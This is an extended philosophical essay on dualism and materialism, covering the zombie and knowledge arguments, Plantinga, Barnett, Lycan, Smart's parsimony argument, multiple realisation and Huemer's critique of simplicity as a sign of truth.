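3. If a zombie is possible, the physical facts do not by themselves settle whether there is any experience.
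4. So experience is something over and above the physical.

Chalmers thinks that laws of nature tie experience to brains, so an actual physical duplicate of you would feel what you feel rather than be a zombie. Gertler compares this with a world in which lighting candles and reciting certain words always summons a spirit. A law would connect the ritual to the spirit, but that would not make the spirit physical.

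Most critics attack the second premise. Antoine Arnauld argued against Descartes in 1641 that failing to see that something is impossible is not the same as seeing that it is possible. Someone may be certain that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle and still doubt that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides. They seem to conceive of a right-angled triangle without that property, but no such triangle is possible.

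Materialists also point out that people seem able to conceive of water that is not H₂O, although water could not be anything else. *Undefeated dualism* (Bogardus 2012) answers that these people are imagining some other watery liquid, which is possible, and wrongly describing it as water. Saul Kripke had argued that the same explanation doesn't work for pain, because something can look like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain.

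This is a good answer to the example of water but not to Arnauld's, in which the person is mistaken because they don't understand triangles well enough. We may not understand brains well enough either. Gertler replies on the dualist's behalf that the details don't matter, because any physical description will concern only structure and dynamics. She adds that our ignorance of future physics should also make materialists less confident that everything fits such a description. That is fair, but it doesn't make the possibility of zombies any easier to establish. An undecided person has some reason to think that experience isn't physical, but not enough to be confident.

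Even if Jackson and Chalmers are right, neither has given an argument for a soul. A property dualist can agree that Mary learns a non-physical fact and that a zombie is possible, and still think that brains are what have experiences. Chalmers's duplicate lacks feelings, but its possibility leaves open what kind of thing has them in our own case.

Physicalists claim that the physical facts necessitate everything else, and Gertler notes that no set of observed correlations could establish that. Physicalists therefore need armchair reasoning as much as dualists do. But someone who claims only that no souls actually exist can leave open what would be possible under other laws of nature.

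### Outlasting one's body

In *Against Materialism*, the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga argues about the person instead of the experience. He imagines reading the comics in a newspaper while, within a microsecond, new cells replace all the cells in his body and God annihilates the old ones.

1. It is possible that I would go on existing through such a replacement.
2. My body would not go on existing through it.
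3. So it is possible for me to exist when my body does not.
4. It is not possible for my body to exist when my body does not.
5. So something is true of me that is not true of my body, and I am not my body.

The second premise needs a defence, because our bodies survive the gradual replacement of their matter. Plantinga replies that rapid replacement would destroy the body ("speed kills"). A new cell becomes part of a body only when it starts to exchange signals and nourishment with the other cells. Until then it is only inside the body, like a swallowed goldfish. If replacement is faster than this process, the old body is gone before the new cells can become part of it. He gives a separate version for the brain, in which the two halves take turns working and God replaces whichever half is resting.

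Plantinga considers the objection that a person might be an event, like a battle that continues even though the commander replaces every soldier after thirty seconds. He replies that some event would continue through the replacement of his cells, but this doesn't show that it would be the event that is him.

The same doubt applies to his first premise. Somebody would still be reading the comics, but if I am my body, that reader would be a new person with my memories. The reader would notice no difference, just as the last of Kant's thinking substances would remember a life it had not lived. Imagining myself reading without interruption therefore doesn't show who is reading at the end. Whether I could survive depends on whether I am my body, so someone undecided about that needs an independent reason to grant the premise.

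Someone could also accept the whole argument without believing in souls. Locke's followers hold that what matters is continuity of consciousness, which might pass to a new body as a program passes to a new computer. Plantinga concludes that a person is immaterial by assuming that each person is a substance, meaning a thing in its own right and not a pattern or a series of events. Hume and Vasubandhu rejected that assumption, and neither did so for materialist reasons.

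Plantinga's second argument is that no material event could be about anything in the way that a belief about the American War of Independence is about that war. Lycan, though a materialist, thinks this problem is harder for materialists than the problem of feelings, and calls their current theories of it feeble. But the fact that materialists haven't solved the problem doesn't show that they can't. It is also hard to say how an event in an immaterial thing could be about a war.

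### Why a pair of people feels nothing

If you and I pinch our arms, you feel a pain and I feel a pain, but the pair of us does not feel a third one. It seems absurd to suppose that it could. Barnett, in *You are Simple*, builds an argument on this observation:

1. It is impossible for a pair of people to be conscious itself, as distinct from its members being conscious.
2. Something must explain this.
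3. Either pairs lack the right number of parts, kind of parts, relations between parts or structure, or some combination of these, or else nothing with parts can be conscious.
4. No combination of number, kind, relations and structure explains it.
5. So nothing with parts can be conscious. A brain has parts, so you are not your brain.

Most of David Barnett's paper defends the fourth premise. The number of people seems not to matter, because the whole population of the world is no more plausible as a single feeler than a pair is. To test whether the relations between people matter, Barnett imagines scientists shrinking two people, training them to do the work of the two halves of Paul McCartney's brain, and putting them in his skull. McCartney might still feel a pinch, but it seems absurd that the two people inside would together be the one who feels it.

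Barnett then imagines a brain whose neurons sit in separate containers miles apart, connected by radio. Every Monday, a human understudy fills in for each neuron so that it can rest. He finds it absurd that this scattered system could be you on a Monday, and no less absurd on other days. Finally, he imagines looking at McCartney's intact body through magic goggles that reveal its particles, spread out like the stars in a galaxy. The body then seems no better a candidate for consciousness than a galaxy.

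Barnett admits that there are ways to avoid the argument's conclusion and doesn't expect to persuade confident materialists. The argument is weakest where it relies on the goggles. Through them, a living bacterium would also look like a cloud of specks, and nobody could see that it was alive. Yet biologists explain its life by how its particles interact. An observer who looks only at the particles may miss what matters about their organisation. We should therefore expect to have trouble seeing a cloud of particles as conscious, whether or not it is.

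Barnett compares his argument with the evidence from correlations between minds and brains by imagining that we found little men in our heads whose states matched our mental states. He doubts that we could seriously believe we were those crowds of men. But if disabling some of them removed a person's memory, and putting them all to sleep removed consciousness, many of us might start to take the idea seriously. His intuition about the crowd is evidence, but it is hard to know how long we would keep it after discoveries like these.

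Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, argues only that our naive conception of a conscious being requires it to have no parts. He thinks this conception produces several famous intuitions, including that zombies are possible and that a swarm of bees could not feel pain. If he is right, these intuitions are not independent evidence. He accepts that a strong argument that conscious beings can have parts would also be a strong argument for dismissing all of these intuitions.

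Rickabaugh (2025) maintains in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness* that nobody has yet defeated Barnett's argument. If the argument succeeds, it supports the soul more strongly than the Mary and zombie arguments do, because it also rules out the usual property dualism, on which brains have experiences. It still depends on experiences belonging to someone. A person who thinks, like Vasubandhu, that experiences form a stream without an owner can agree that no pair of people is conscious and also deny that anything simple is conscious.

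Suppose a dualist has shown that there is an immaterial thinker. Many dualists accept that it needs a working body to think, and say that bodily activity causes its thoughts. Olson (2021), in *The Dualist Project and the Remote-Control Objection*, asks why a material thing that can cause thinking can't itself think. The question doesn't refute dualism, because an oven can make bread without being bread. But Olson is right that dualists need to answer it. Barnett could say that material things have parts, but he would still need to explain why having parts prevents thinking.

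### Are souls worse than non-physical feelings?

Many philosophers accept that experience is non-physical but think belief in souls is absurd. Lycan argues that belief in souls is hardly less plausible than their own view. He finds that five of nine standard objections to souls apply just as strongly to non-physical properties. These concern interaction with matter, the laws of physics, location in space, knowledge of other minds, and what makes an experience belong to one mind instead of another. He thinks the other four count only slightly more against souls: that souls are needless extras, that thought depends on the brain, that nothing pairs a soul with a body, and that evolution could not have produced one.

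Two further objections apply only to property dualism. First, elsewhere in nature, the properties of a whole consist in how its parts are arranged. A brain with non-physical feelings would be an exception, whereas it is unsurprising for an immaterial thing to have immaterial properties. Second, it is puzzling how a physical brain could be aware of its own non-physical properties. In his abstract, Lycan concludes that substance dualism is no less plausible than property dualism, but his final verdict is more guarded, and he says property dualism is perhaps a little better off.

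Lycan's comparison is useful against property dualists who reject souls only because of the interaction problem, since many of them think that experiences move bodies and so face the same problem. But there are good reasons to think the gap between the two views is wider than he allows.

Lycan compares property dualism and belief in souls "as theories only", setting aside the arguments in favour of each. The knowledge and conceivability arguments, if they work, support both views equally, because believers in souls also think that experience is non-physical, so other considerations must settle the choice. The property dualist gives a controversial description of feelings, which we already know about, whereas the believer in souls adds a further thing. To justify adding it, the believer needs an argument like Plantinga's or Barnett's, or a direct awareness of the soul, which Hume and many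 others fail to find.

The dependence of thought on the brain also matters more than Lycan suggests. Property dualists expect anaesthetics to stop experience, but believers in souls need a further claim to explain why anaesthetics do so.

Lycan's two objections to property dualism raise similar problems for belief in souls. It is odd that a purely physical thing should acquire non-physical feelings, but at least as odd that a new immaterial thing should come into existence whenever a brain develops. A believer can avoid this by saying that God creates each soul, but that requires a much larger hypothesis. As for awareness, a soul may know its own feelings directly, but that knowledge must still reach the brain before the person can write it down. Someone convinced by the Mary thought experiment therefore has reason to prefer a view with non-physical feelings but no souls.

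### Unequal standards of evidence

Deviatko argues that philosophers ask more of dualists than of physicalists. He says they treat dualism as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, a standard that Carl Sagan recommended for such claims and that Hume had applied to reports of miracles. Deviatko agrees that a higher standard can be reasonable, since dualism claims that more exists than physicalism does. But he thinks the present difference in standards depends on unstated assumptions in favour of physicalism.

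His main example is Jackson's later rejection of his own knowledge argument. Howard Robinson reconstructs Jackson's reasoning roughly as follows. If the argument is sound and physics is causally complete, then the non-physical qualities of experience have no effects, which is not credible. The success of science obliges us to believe that physics is complete, so the argument must contain a mistake. Deviatko complains that the dualist has to supply a careful argument while the opponent simply assumes completeness. Robinson adds that Jackson's reasoning doesn't show where the mistake is.

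We can legitimately reject an argument whose conclusion conflicts with something well supported, even before we find the mistake. Physiologists' failure to find any nonphysical interference in living bodies supports the completeness of physics, so completeness is not a bare assumption. Deviatko allows that physicalists may have independent reasons for accepting it. His complaint is fairer when philosophers move from completeness to the claim that experience is physical without saying why they reject the possibility that experience is nonphysical and has no effects.

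Demanding extraordinary evidence for a hypothesis means giving it a low prior probability, so that only a large likelihood ratio can make it credible. That is fair if the low prior rests on something other than a belief in materialism. For a soul that acts on the body or thinks without the brain, it can rest on physiology and the effects of brain damage. Those findings don't count in the same way against non-physical feelings that accompany brain activity, so critics need another reason to demand more evidence from a property dualist than from a physicalist.

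Philosophers commonly treat the judgment that an imagined person lacks knowledge as evidence about what knowledge is. Bogardus argues that, to be consistent, they should also treat the strong impression that pain is not a brain state as evidence. Even materialists report having this impression. Papineau, for example, says that we find it almost impossible to shake off the thought that feelings are something additional to the brain. Bogardus concludes that we ought to be dualists unless something defeats this impression. But by "dualism" he means that at least one type of mental state is not identical with any type of brain state or other state that materialists could accept. If that is true, reductive materialism is false, but it doesn't follow that we have souls.

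### Explaining the intuition

Some critics hope to discredit dualism by explaining why people find it attractive. A Big Think article on consciousness calls intuitive dualism a psychological bias. In *Wait, But Why?*, a reply to a theologian's defence of the soul, Ritchie (2021) argues that Christians don't need dualism and have reason to question the intuition behind it. The psychologist Paul Bloom had earlier proposed that people are natural dualists, who from early childhood think of bodies and minds as separate.

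Psychologists can test Bloom's proposal by questioning people in different societies. If he is right, people everywhere should be more ready to say that knowledge or desires continue after death than that bodily functions do.

If belief in souls varied widely between societies, critics couldn't easily dismiss it as a universal bias, and believers couldn't easily appeal to what everybody naturally thinks. But knowing how much the belief varies wouldn't settle whether most people see pain as different from brain activity, since someone can see them as different and still expect everything to end at death.

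An explanation discredits a belief when it shows that you would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Scientists can explain in detail why you believe there is a table in front of you, but the table is part of their explanation, so the explanation doesn't discredit your belief.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols offered an explanation of this kind in 2011. They proposed that people attribute minds through a fast, automatic process that responds to eyes, apparent interaction and distinctive movement, and a slower process that relies on theory. A brain on a table has no eyes and doesn't move, so even someone who believes in theory that it could be conscious gets no gut feeling that it is. If the fast process is the source of the dualist intuition, the intuition is very weak evidence for dualism, because the process would respond the same way whether or not brains have feelings.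 This explanation doesn't assume materialism.

Bogardus replies that the explanation would discredit too much. The fast process also produces no response to misaligned floorboards, yet we rightly remain certain that being a misaligned floorboard is not the same as being in pain. But we have other grounds for that certainty, since floorboards can be misaligned when nobody is in pain, so it can survive the loss of one source of support. The floorboard example doesn't show that the dualist intuition has other support of this kind.

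His other reply is better. When two concepts have no known connection, people usually suspend judgment. Someone who knows only the name "Chomolungma" has no impression either way about whether it is Mount Everest (it is). But people who think about pain and neurons often have a definite impression that they are different. An explanation has to account for that impression, and the lack of a known connection between the concepts isn't enough. Papineau's idea of the faint copy might account for it, but Bogardus correctly points out that describing a possible source of error doesn't show that it is the actual source.

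The zombie raises a harder problem for anyone who relies on these intuitions. By definition, your zombie duplicate would say that pain can't be a brain state, and would defend the knowledge argument as forcefully as you do. If physics is complete, physical causes are enough to produce these statements in our world too. People are then equally likely to make them whether or not experience is physical, so the statements aren't evidence for either view. The dualist can answer that the evidence is the experience itself, which the zombie lacks, and not what anyone says about it. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that we might not have experiences, but a weaker defence of the claim that they aren't physical, because having a pain doesn't by itself tell us what pain is.

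## Simplicity: from mind-brain correlation to identity

Having a pain doesn't tell us what pain is. Brain research shows that pains and brain processes occur together, but they would do so whether they were one thing or two. Many materialists think we should conclude that they are one thing because that view is simpler. Smart (1959) gave the classic version of this argument in *Sensations and Brain Processes*.

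### Smart's argument

Smart's main example is an after-image, such as the yellowish-orange patch that lingers in someone's vision after a bright light. He asked what people are reporting when they report one, and wanted to avoid the answer that it is something "irreducibly psychical". His main reason was Occam's razor, another name for the principle of parsimony. Scientists were coming to understand living things as physical and chemical mechanisms, and sensations looked like the only exception. The argument runs roughly as follows:

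1. Whenever someone has a sensation of a given kind, a brain process of a given kind is going on.
2. The sensation either is that brain process or is something in addition to it.
3. Both views fit everything we could observe.
4. If sensations are something in addition, there must be basic laws of nature that tie them to brain processes.
5. No philosophical argument compels us to think that sensations are something in addition.
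6. When two views fit the facts equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer kinds of thing and fewer unexplained laws.
7. So we should believe that sensations are brain processes.

Smart thought that experiments could show that sensations depend on the brain and not on the heart or liver. But he thought no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism.

The extra laws bothered Smart most. He borrowed Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for the nonphysical sensations that such laws would connect to the physical world. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws about simple things such as particles, not about billions of neurons in a particular arrangement. The same objection appears in the Notre Dame slides.

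He compared dualism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth in about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence could refute Gosse, but his theory leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as the shape of each pterodactyl bone. The comparison is a little unfair to dualists, because a single law could cover every headache, whereas Gosse's theory leaves every fossil as a separate unexplained fact.

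Smart argued that simplicity settles the question in favour of brain processes only if there are no cogent arguments for dualism, and he spent most of the paper answering eight objections to show that there are none. So although he confessed that he could not believe in danglers, his argument does not take materialism for granted.

Smart was least confident of his answer to an objection about properties. Even if having an after-image is a brain process, people seem to recognise it by some feature, such as its yellowish look, that is missing from any description of a brain process. Smart replied that someone who reports an after-image is saying only that something is going on in them like what goes on when they see an orange in good light. The report leaves open what that something is, just as "someone telephoned" leaves open whether it was the doctor. Smart admitted that this works only if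 people can notice that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect.

People can sometimes notice a resemblance they can't pin down, as they do between members of a family. But someone with a toothache seems to notice that it hurts, not only that it resembles earlier toothaches. Someone undecided about materialism can therefore reasonably hesitate to accept Smart's claim that no argument compels us to be dualists, especially after considering the Mary thought experiment.

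### Why identities seem to need no explanation

Smart used "is" to mean strict identity. Lightning is an electrical discharge, so the flash and the discharge are a single event. The word "lightning" doesn't mean "electrical discharge", which is why people could talk about lightning for thousands of years without knowing what it was. In the same way, someone who has never heard of neurons can talk about aches. Smart wrote, "You cannot correlate something with itself." A footprint can be correlated with a burglar because they are different things, and a detective can ask how the burglar made it.

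*Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris 2011) quotes an early paper in which Jaegwon Kim says that a correlation "cries out for an explanation", but that it is nonsense to ask why Cicero is Tully, since these are two names for one man. If a pain and a brain process are two things, we can ask why they always occur together, and the dualist can answer only by citing a basic law. The question does not arise if the pain is the brain process.

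Morris thinks identity theorists have overstated this. Suppose a scientist has explained why H₂O molecules formed a lattice. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O still lacks an explanation of why the water froze, and the identity supplies it by connecting two descriptions of one event. But if connecting descriptions is enough for an explanation, we can explain identities too. The Morning Star is the Evening Star because each is Venus. Morris doesn't think admitting this does identity theorists much harm. They still need to explain why one process strikes us so differently when we feel it and when we study it. Papineau's idea of the faint copy was meant to do that.

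Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, raises a more serious difficulty. Defenders of Smart's conclusion now often present it as an ordinary scientific inference. They argue that types of experience are identical to the types of physical state they always occur with, because identity explains the correlation better than any rival. Eronen answers that scientists infer identity from properties that two things share, not just from their always occurring together, and then test it.

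Lightning fits Eronen's description. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen features that lightning shared with electric sparks, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, the crack and the power to melt metal. He then proposed an experiment to test whether metal points would draw lightning as they drew sparks. Eronen's main example is James Clerk Maxwell, who concluded in 1865 that light is an electromagnetic wave because he calculated that such waves travel at almost exactly the measured speed of light. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz confirmed that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere, as light does.

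Properties that always occur together are often different properties. With some exceptions, an animal has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but having a heart isn't the same as having a circulatory system. Physicists have found that a particle is a fermion if and only if it has half-integer spin, but they haven't concluded that these are one property.

A materialist can reply that pains and brain processes do share properties. They begin and end together, they grow stronger together, and some experiences match the accompanying brain activity in structure. But a dualist who holds that laws tie each feature of an experience to a feature of brain activity would expect the same matches. Eronen objects to the claim that identity is the best explanation of the correlations by the standards of science, and he seems to be right about that. He doesn't claim to have refuted the identity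 theory, and he allows that the correlations may be evidence for it.

### An extra object or an extra property

Smart's conclusion is about feelings. People often confuse his argument with another, on which the soul is an unnecessary extra object, like a fairy, so anyone who believes in it has to provide the evidence. One can reject souls and also reject the inference from correlation to identity. Kim did both, in separate chapters of *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). By then Kim thought that mental properties reduce to physical ones, except for the intrinsic features of feelings. One reason for the exception, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, was that we can conceive of itches that have all the causes and effects of pains.

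The philosopher Keith Parsons put the case against the extra object in a 2017 blog post, Secular Frontier's *Soulless*. Jacobus Erasmus, a Christian writer, accused Parsons of circularity. With the clarifications that Parsons, in *Response to Dr. Jacobus Erasmus on the Soul*, made in answer, the argument goes like this:

1. Human beings think and feel.
2. Human beings are physical beings.
3. So some physical beings think and feel.
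4. If we observe that things of some kind do something, we should presume that they can do it, and not that something unobserved does it for them.
5. So the burden of proof falls on those who say that souls do our thinking.

Erasmus objected that calling the brain the thing that thinks merely describes the view that there are no souls. He wrote that the only thing everybody knows is that a person's brain and mental life are correlated. Parsons answered that his premise was about human beings, not brains, and that he had assumed nothing about whether there is more to a human being than the physical.

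Erasmus had some excuse, because the original post called human beings "configurations of matter", and a dualist thinks that a human being is matter together with a soul. In the later version, a dualist can accept the first three steps, since people obviously have bodies, so the argument depends on the fourth. That step doesn't mention matter, and someone undecided about materialism would use it elsewhere. For example, when a dog barks, nobody supposes that something hidden in the dog is doing the barking. But this presumption can be wrong. Someone who had never seen a radio might presume that it was thinking up the news itself, and would have to change their mind after learning about transmitters.

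Parsons also placed the burden of proof on believers because neuroscientists have long worked on the assumption that the brain is sufficient for all mental activity, and he thought their success gave the assumption some authority. Erasmus cited Riccardo Manzotti and Paolo Moderato, who think most neuroscientists are dualists without realising it. Parsons replied with quotations from Francis Crick and others who plainly say the opposite. The working assumptions of successful researchers deserve some trust, but less than results that could have come out either way.

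Parsons points out that Chalmers accepts this assumption, although the zombie argument is meant to show that experience is not physical. A property dualist can therefore accept Parsons's whole argument. Erasmus in effect concedes this, because he uses "non-dualism" for every view without souls, explicitly including property dualism. If Parsons had assumed his conclusion, he would have assumed only that there are no souls, a much weaker claim than reductive materialism.

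Erasmus adds that dualism should be the starting point if most people find it intuitive, and that both sides of a controversial question have to give reasons. Johnson reports in *Do souls exist?* that nearly all of the general public believes in souls, but far fewer philosophers and scientists do. Popularity can't settle who has the burden of proof, since a belief may be popular for reasons unrelated to its truth. But Erasmus is right that anyone who asserts that there are no souls has to give reasons, though someone who merely declines to believe in them needs fewer.

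Some critics reply with Bertrand Russell's teapot. *The Spirit Level*, The Common Reader's review of a book against the soul, brings it up. Russell imagined someone claiming that a teapot too small for any telescope to see is in orbit, and said that the claimant has to prove it. We are confident that there is no such teapot because we know how a teapot would get into orbit, and nobody has launched one. We have no such knowledge of how souls would arise. The comparison works only if, as with the teapot, there is nothing for the soul to explain.

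Parsons argues that it does. He asks which animals have souls if mental abilities require them. Any line between frogs and monkeys, or between *Homo erectus* and its ancestors, looks arbitrary. Erasmus answers that all animals have souls, of different grades. Parsons responds with the example of the sea slug *Aplysia*, which learns to withdraw its gills at a harmless shock if experimenters pair the shock with a painful stimulus. Biologists can explain this by changes in the connections between a few large neurons, so a soul isn't needed to explain it.

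This is a good objection to anyone who says that learning or reasoning requires a soul. A dualist might say instead that only conscious experience does. The line between animals with and without souls would then be the line between those that feel and those that don't, which everybody finds hard to draw. Parsons replies that it is no clearer how a soul could produce experience than how a brain could. If he is right, positing a soul adds an object to the world without making experience any less mysterious. Dualists such as Barnett disagree because they think that nothing with parts could be conscious. The burden-of-proof argument shows only that they need an argument of that kind, not that they are wrong.

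### One kind of pain, several kinds of nervous system

Lycan agrees that simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, but calls it "a very posterior reason". Nearly everything else has to be equal first, and dualists have pointed to many features that seem to distinguish feelings from brain processes. Smart could accept that simplicity comes so late, since he relies on it only if there are no cogent arguments for dualism, but he and Lycan disagree about whether that condition holds.

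Lycan considers it a more decisive objection that the correlations Smart needed never turned up. Smart's argument requires each type of mental state to correlate with a type of brain state. Lycan takes an example from Daniel Dennett, the belief that someone has assassinated a Frenchman in Trafalgar Square. Thousands of people might share this belief, but there are no "Frenchman" neurons, and neuroscientists have no reason to expect these people's brains to have anything in common that can be described in neuroscientific terms.

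The example is not quite fair to Smart, who wrote about sensations, not beliefs. A belief about Trafalgar Square plausibly depends on a person's relations to the square as well as on their brain, whereas a toothache doesn't depend on anything so remote. Lycan allows that a few type-by-type correlations may hold within a species.

Sensations are less of a problem for identity theory until we compare species. Octopuses tend their wounds and avoid places where they were hurt, so many biologists think they feel pain. But their nervous systems evolved separately from ours, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Suppose that pain in people goes with one neural process, H, and pain in octopuses with a different one, O. If pain were identical with H, octopuses could not feel it, because they don't have H. If it were identical with O, people could not feel it. So pain would not be identical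 with either. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different physical processes underlie the same kind of mental state.

Identity theorists can retreat to the claim that pain is one physical state, H, in people and another, O, in octopuses. This fits the evidence, but they must still explain what H and O have in common that makes both pain. If they answer that both hurt, they are appealing to the feature that dualists think is not physical.

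Melnyk offers another solution. He thinks the simplest explanation of the correlations is that mental states either are neural states or are realised by them, in the way that containing cyanide realises being poisonous. H and O would then both meet the condition for being pain, and the argument would support non-reductive physicalism. But the argument works only if we can specify that condition without mentioning how pain feels, and an undecided person may doubt that we can.

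John Hubbard argues that only a reductionist materialism is more economical than dualism. If pain is not identical with any physical property, the non-reductive physicalist has to count as many properties as the property dualist. The physicalist does need fewer laws, because once H is present and meets the condition, no further law is needed to produce pain. The property dualist needs one law for H and another for O, unless a single law ties pain to some organisation that people and octopuses share.

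Philosophers still dispute how much multiple realisation undermines identity theory. Yaqub's *Mental Types* defends the multiple realisation argument against Kim's criticisms and concludes that mental types in general don't reduce to physical ones. Melnyk cites Polger and Shapiro's warning against exaggerating how much multiple realisation there is, and notes that a dualist could accept it as easily as a physicalist. Multiple realisation doesn't support the existence of souls, because a soul could feel pain when either process occurred, but an octopus could also feel pain without a soul.

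### Other ways to have only one kind of thing

Suppose someone established that pain is a certain brain process. Identity works in both directions, so that brain process would also be pain, and we could still ask whether this one thing is fundamentally physical, mental or neither. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), all the main alternatives to substance dualism avoid the interaction problem by allowing only one substance, but they differ over what that substance is.

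Idealists think that reality is fundamentally mental, so that a rock is a pattern in experience, and neutral monists think that it is fundamentally neither mental nor physical. Like materialism, each view has one basic kind of thing and needs no laws to connect two kinds. If we only count kinds, the three views are equally simple. *The necessity of idealism* (2018) describes idealism as almost totally neglected in a debate that physicalists and dualists have dominated, so many who appeal to simplicity have probably not made this comparison.

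Some idealists claim that their view is simpler than physicalism, not just equally simple. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that consciousness is the only thing we know with certainty, and that physicalists add a mind-independent world that we can only infer and then have to explain how it produces consciousness. But we also only infer that dinosaurs existed, and that is no reason to doubt it. Idealists also have to say what the far side of the Moon is when nobody is experiencing it. If they say that it exists in the experience of God or of a universal mind, they are inferring something too.

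Counting kinds doesn't even exclude souls, because Berkeley's idealism has only one kind of substance, immaterial spirits, and each of us is one.

The number of kinds of thing each view posits is also less clear than it looks. Melnyk points out that physicalism isn't strictly the view that there is one kind of thing, because electrons and the strong nuclear force may have nothing deep in common except that physicists need both. If so, adding non-physical feelings only makes a long list of kinds slightly longer. Smart's complaint about the strange laws still stands, because it concerns what the new items would be like, not how many there are.

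### What would complete the argument

For Smart's inference to be sound, materialists would first have to establish the correlations. For at least one sensation, researchers would have to identify a neural process that occurs in people whenever they have the sensation and never otherwise, and describe it precisely enough to distinguish it from similar processes. They would then have to do the same for other species, or explain what the different processes have in common. Neuroscientists don't yet agree on which neural activity correlates with seeing a picture.

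Materialists would also have to answer the arguments that feelings have features no brain process has, such as those about Mary and the zombie.

Finally, they would need a reason to call the one remaining thing physical. The best candidate is that physical explanations cover more of the world than mental ones. Physicists can describe stars, rocks and neurons with the same laws, whereas mental descriptions help us only with a small part of the world. If we learn that pain is a neural process, we can connect it with all that chemists know about anaesthetics, but learning that a rock is a pattern in experience doesn't help us predict anything new about the rock. However, idealists and neutral monists can accept all these physical explanations. Chalmers writes in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* that some people are led towards idealism by the thought that science reveals at most the structure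 of matter, not its underlying nature. The reach of physics is a good reason to look for physical explanations of behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that the underlying nature of things isn't mental.

Someone who only wants to show that there are no souls doesn't need any of this. They need to show that a living organism, with or without non-physical feelings, can explain everything a soul would explain. They still have to assume that the view with fewer objects is more likely to be true, and Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, denies that this holds for typical questions in philosophy.

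## Whether simplicity is a sign of truth in this dispute

Huemer accepts that in science and everyday life the simpler theory is more often the true one. He objects that philosophers borrow this preference from scientists without asking what justifies it. If we knew why simplicity is a sign of truth in science, we could check whether the same reason holds for theories about minds. So he considers four explanations of why simpler theories tend to be true and asks whether any of them favours physicalism over dualism.

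### Why simpler theories might tend to be true

One argument that simplicity is a sign of truth is that scientists have discovered many truths, probably because their methods lead towards the truth, and that preferring simple theories is one of those methods. This argument may be circular. If someone asks how we know that scientists have found the truth, and not just theories that have predicted well so far, a natural answer is that this is the simplest explanation of their success, which already assumes that simplicity is a sign of truth.

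The explanation from limits starts from the fact that a theory can't posit fewer than zero things, but there is no largest number it can posit. This means there are infinitely many possible degrees of complexity. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so they have to shrink towards zero, for example by halving at each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). This shows only that extremely complex theories are improbable, since the probabilities could rise before they fell. Huemer thinks a steady fall is more natural, because otherwise we would have to ask what was special about the number at the peak.

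One explanation for preferring simple theories is that there are fewer of them, since people can describe each added thing in several ways. Suppose the truth is as likely to be complex as simple, and there are three simple theories and five complex ones. If the theories within each group are equally likely, each simple theory has a probability of 1/6 and each complex one 1/10. Someone can therefore prefer any simple theory to any complex one without believing that the world is probably simple.

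Huemer favours the explanation that simplicity can be a sign of truth because simpler theories make sharper predictions. Suppose a simple theory allows two outcomes and gives each a probability of 1/2. A more complex theory allows the same two outcomes and two others, and gives each a probability of 1/4. If one of the shared outcomes occurs, it was twice as probable on the simple theory, so the odds in favour of the simple theory over the complex one double. The complex theory does worse because it spreads its probability over more outcomes.

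Curve-fitting works in the same way. A parabola can pass as close as you like to any three points on a graph, but three points rarely lie on a straight line, so when they do, the simpler curve gains support. Adding objects to a theory also makes it more flexible. Urbain Le Verrier explained the irregular motion of Uranus by positing one unseen planet, whose mass and orbit he could adjust to fit the observations. With 83 unseen planets, he would have had 166 quantities to adjust and could have accommodated a far greater range of irregularities.

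### A lamp and a computer

Huemer tests these ideas on an example. You are at home with only a lamp and a computer on, and both go off at the same moment. Either there was a power cut, or the bulb burned out and the computer crashed. A power cut guarantees that they go off together. If each had failed separately at a random moment in a four-hour evening, the chance of their failing within a second of each other would be about 1 in 7,000. The power cut is both the simpler explanation and a much better one.

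Now suppose you leave both on and return six months later to find both off. The lamp comes back on after a power cut, so a cut explains this only if it is still going on. With invented figures, suppose your power is off for one hour in every thousand, and that over six months the bulb has an 80% chance of burning out and the computer a 50% chance of crashing. The chance of finding both off is then 0.001 through a power cut and 0.4 through separate failures, so separate failures are 400 times as probable.

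The power cut is still the simpler explanation, because it involves one cause instead of two. But Huemer says that its simplicity is irrelevant, not merely outweighed. He thinks we need to compare only how probable the two explanations are and how well they account for what we see, and that adding a bonus for the simpler one would be arbitrary.

### Why Huemer thinks physicalists gain nothing

Huemer compares physicalists with dualists about mental states. Both groups believe in pains and brain processes but disagree about how the two are related.

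The record of science does little to show that simplicity is a sign of truth in this dispute, because philosophers have no comparable record of agreement, technology or successful prediction. They also rely more on thought experiments than scientists do, and many of their claims are supposed to be true in every possible world. Huemer says that unless we know why simplicity works in science, extending it to philosophy is a leap of faith.

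The explanation from limits needs an endless series of theories, such as that there is one new planet, that there are two, and so on. Huemer sees no such series here. He thinks the question is how mental states relate to physical ones, and that it has four main answers: physicalism, dualism, idealism and neutral monism.

Counting theories doesn't help physicalists either. Three of those answers allow one basic kind of state, and only dualism allows two. If we gave each group a probability of 1/2, dualism would get the whole 1/2, while physicalism would split its group's share with two other theories and get 1/6. Huemer thinks this grouping is too arbitrary for us to learn anything from it, so he doesn't conclude that dualism is more probable.

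Simplicity might still be a sign of truth if simpler theories make sharper predictions. Dualists can fit almost any pattern of correlations by adjusting the laws that link minds to brains. If pain accompanied a different neural process, they would state a different law. But physicalists can also adjust, by changing their view of which physical states pain consists in or depends on. Huemer concludes that neither side made the riskier prediction, so the correlations favour neither.

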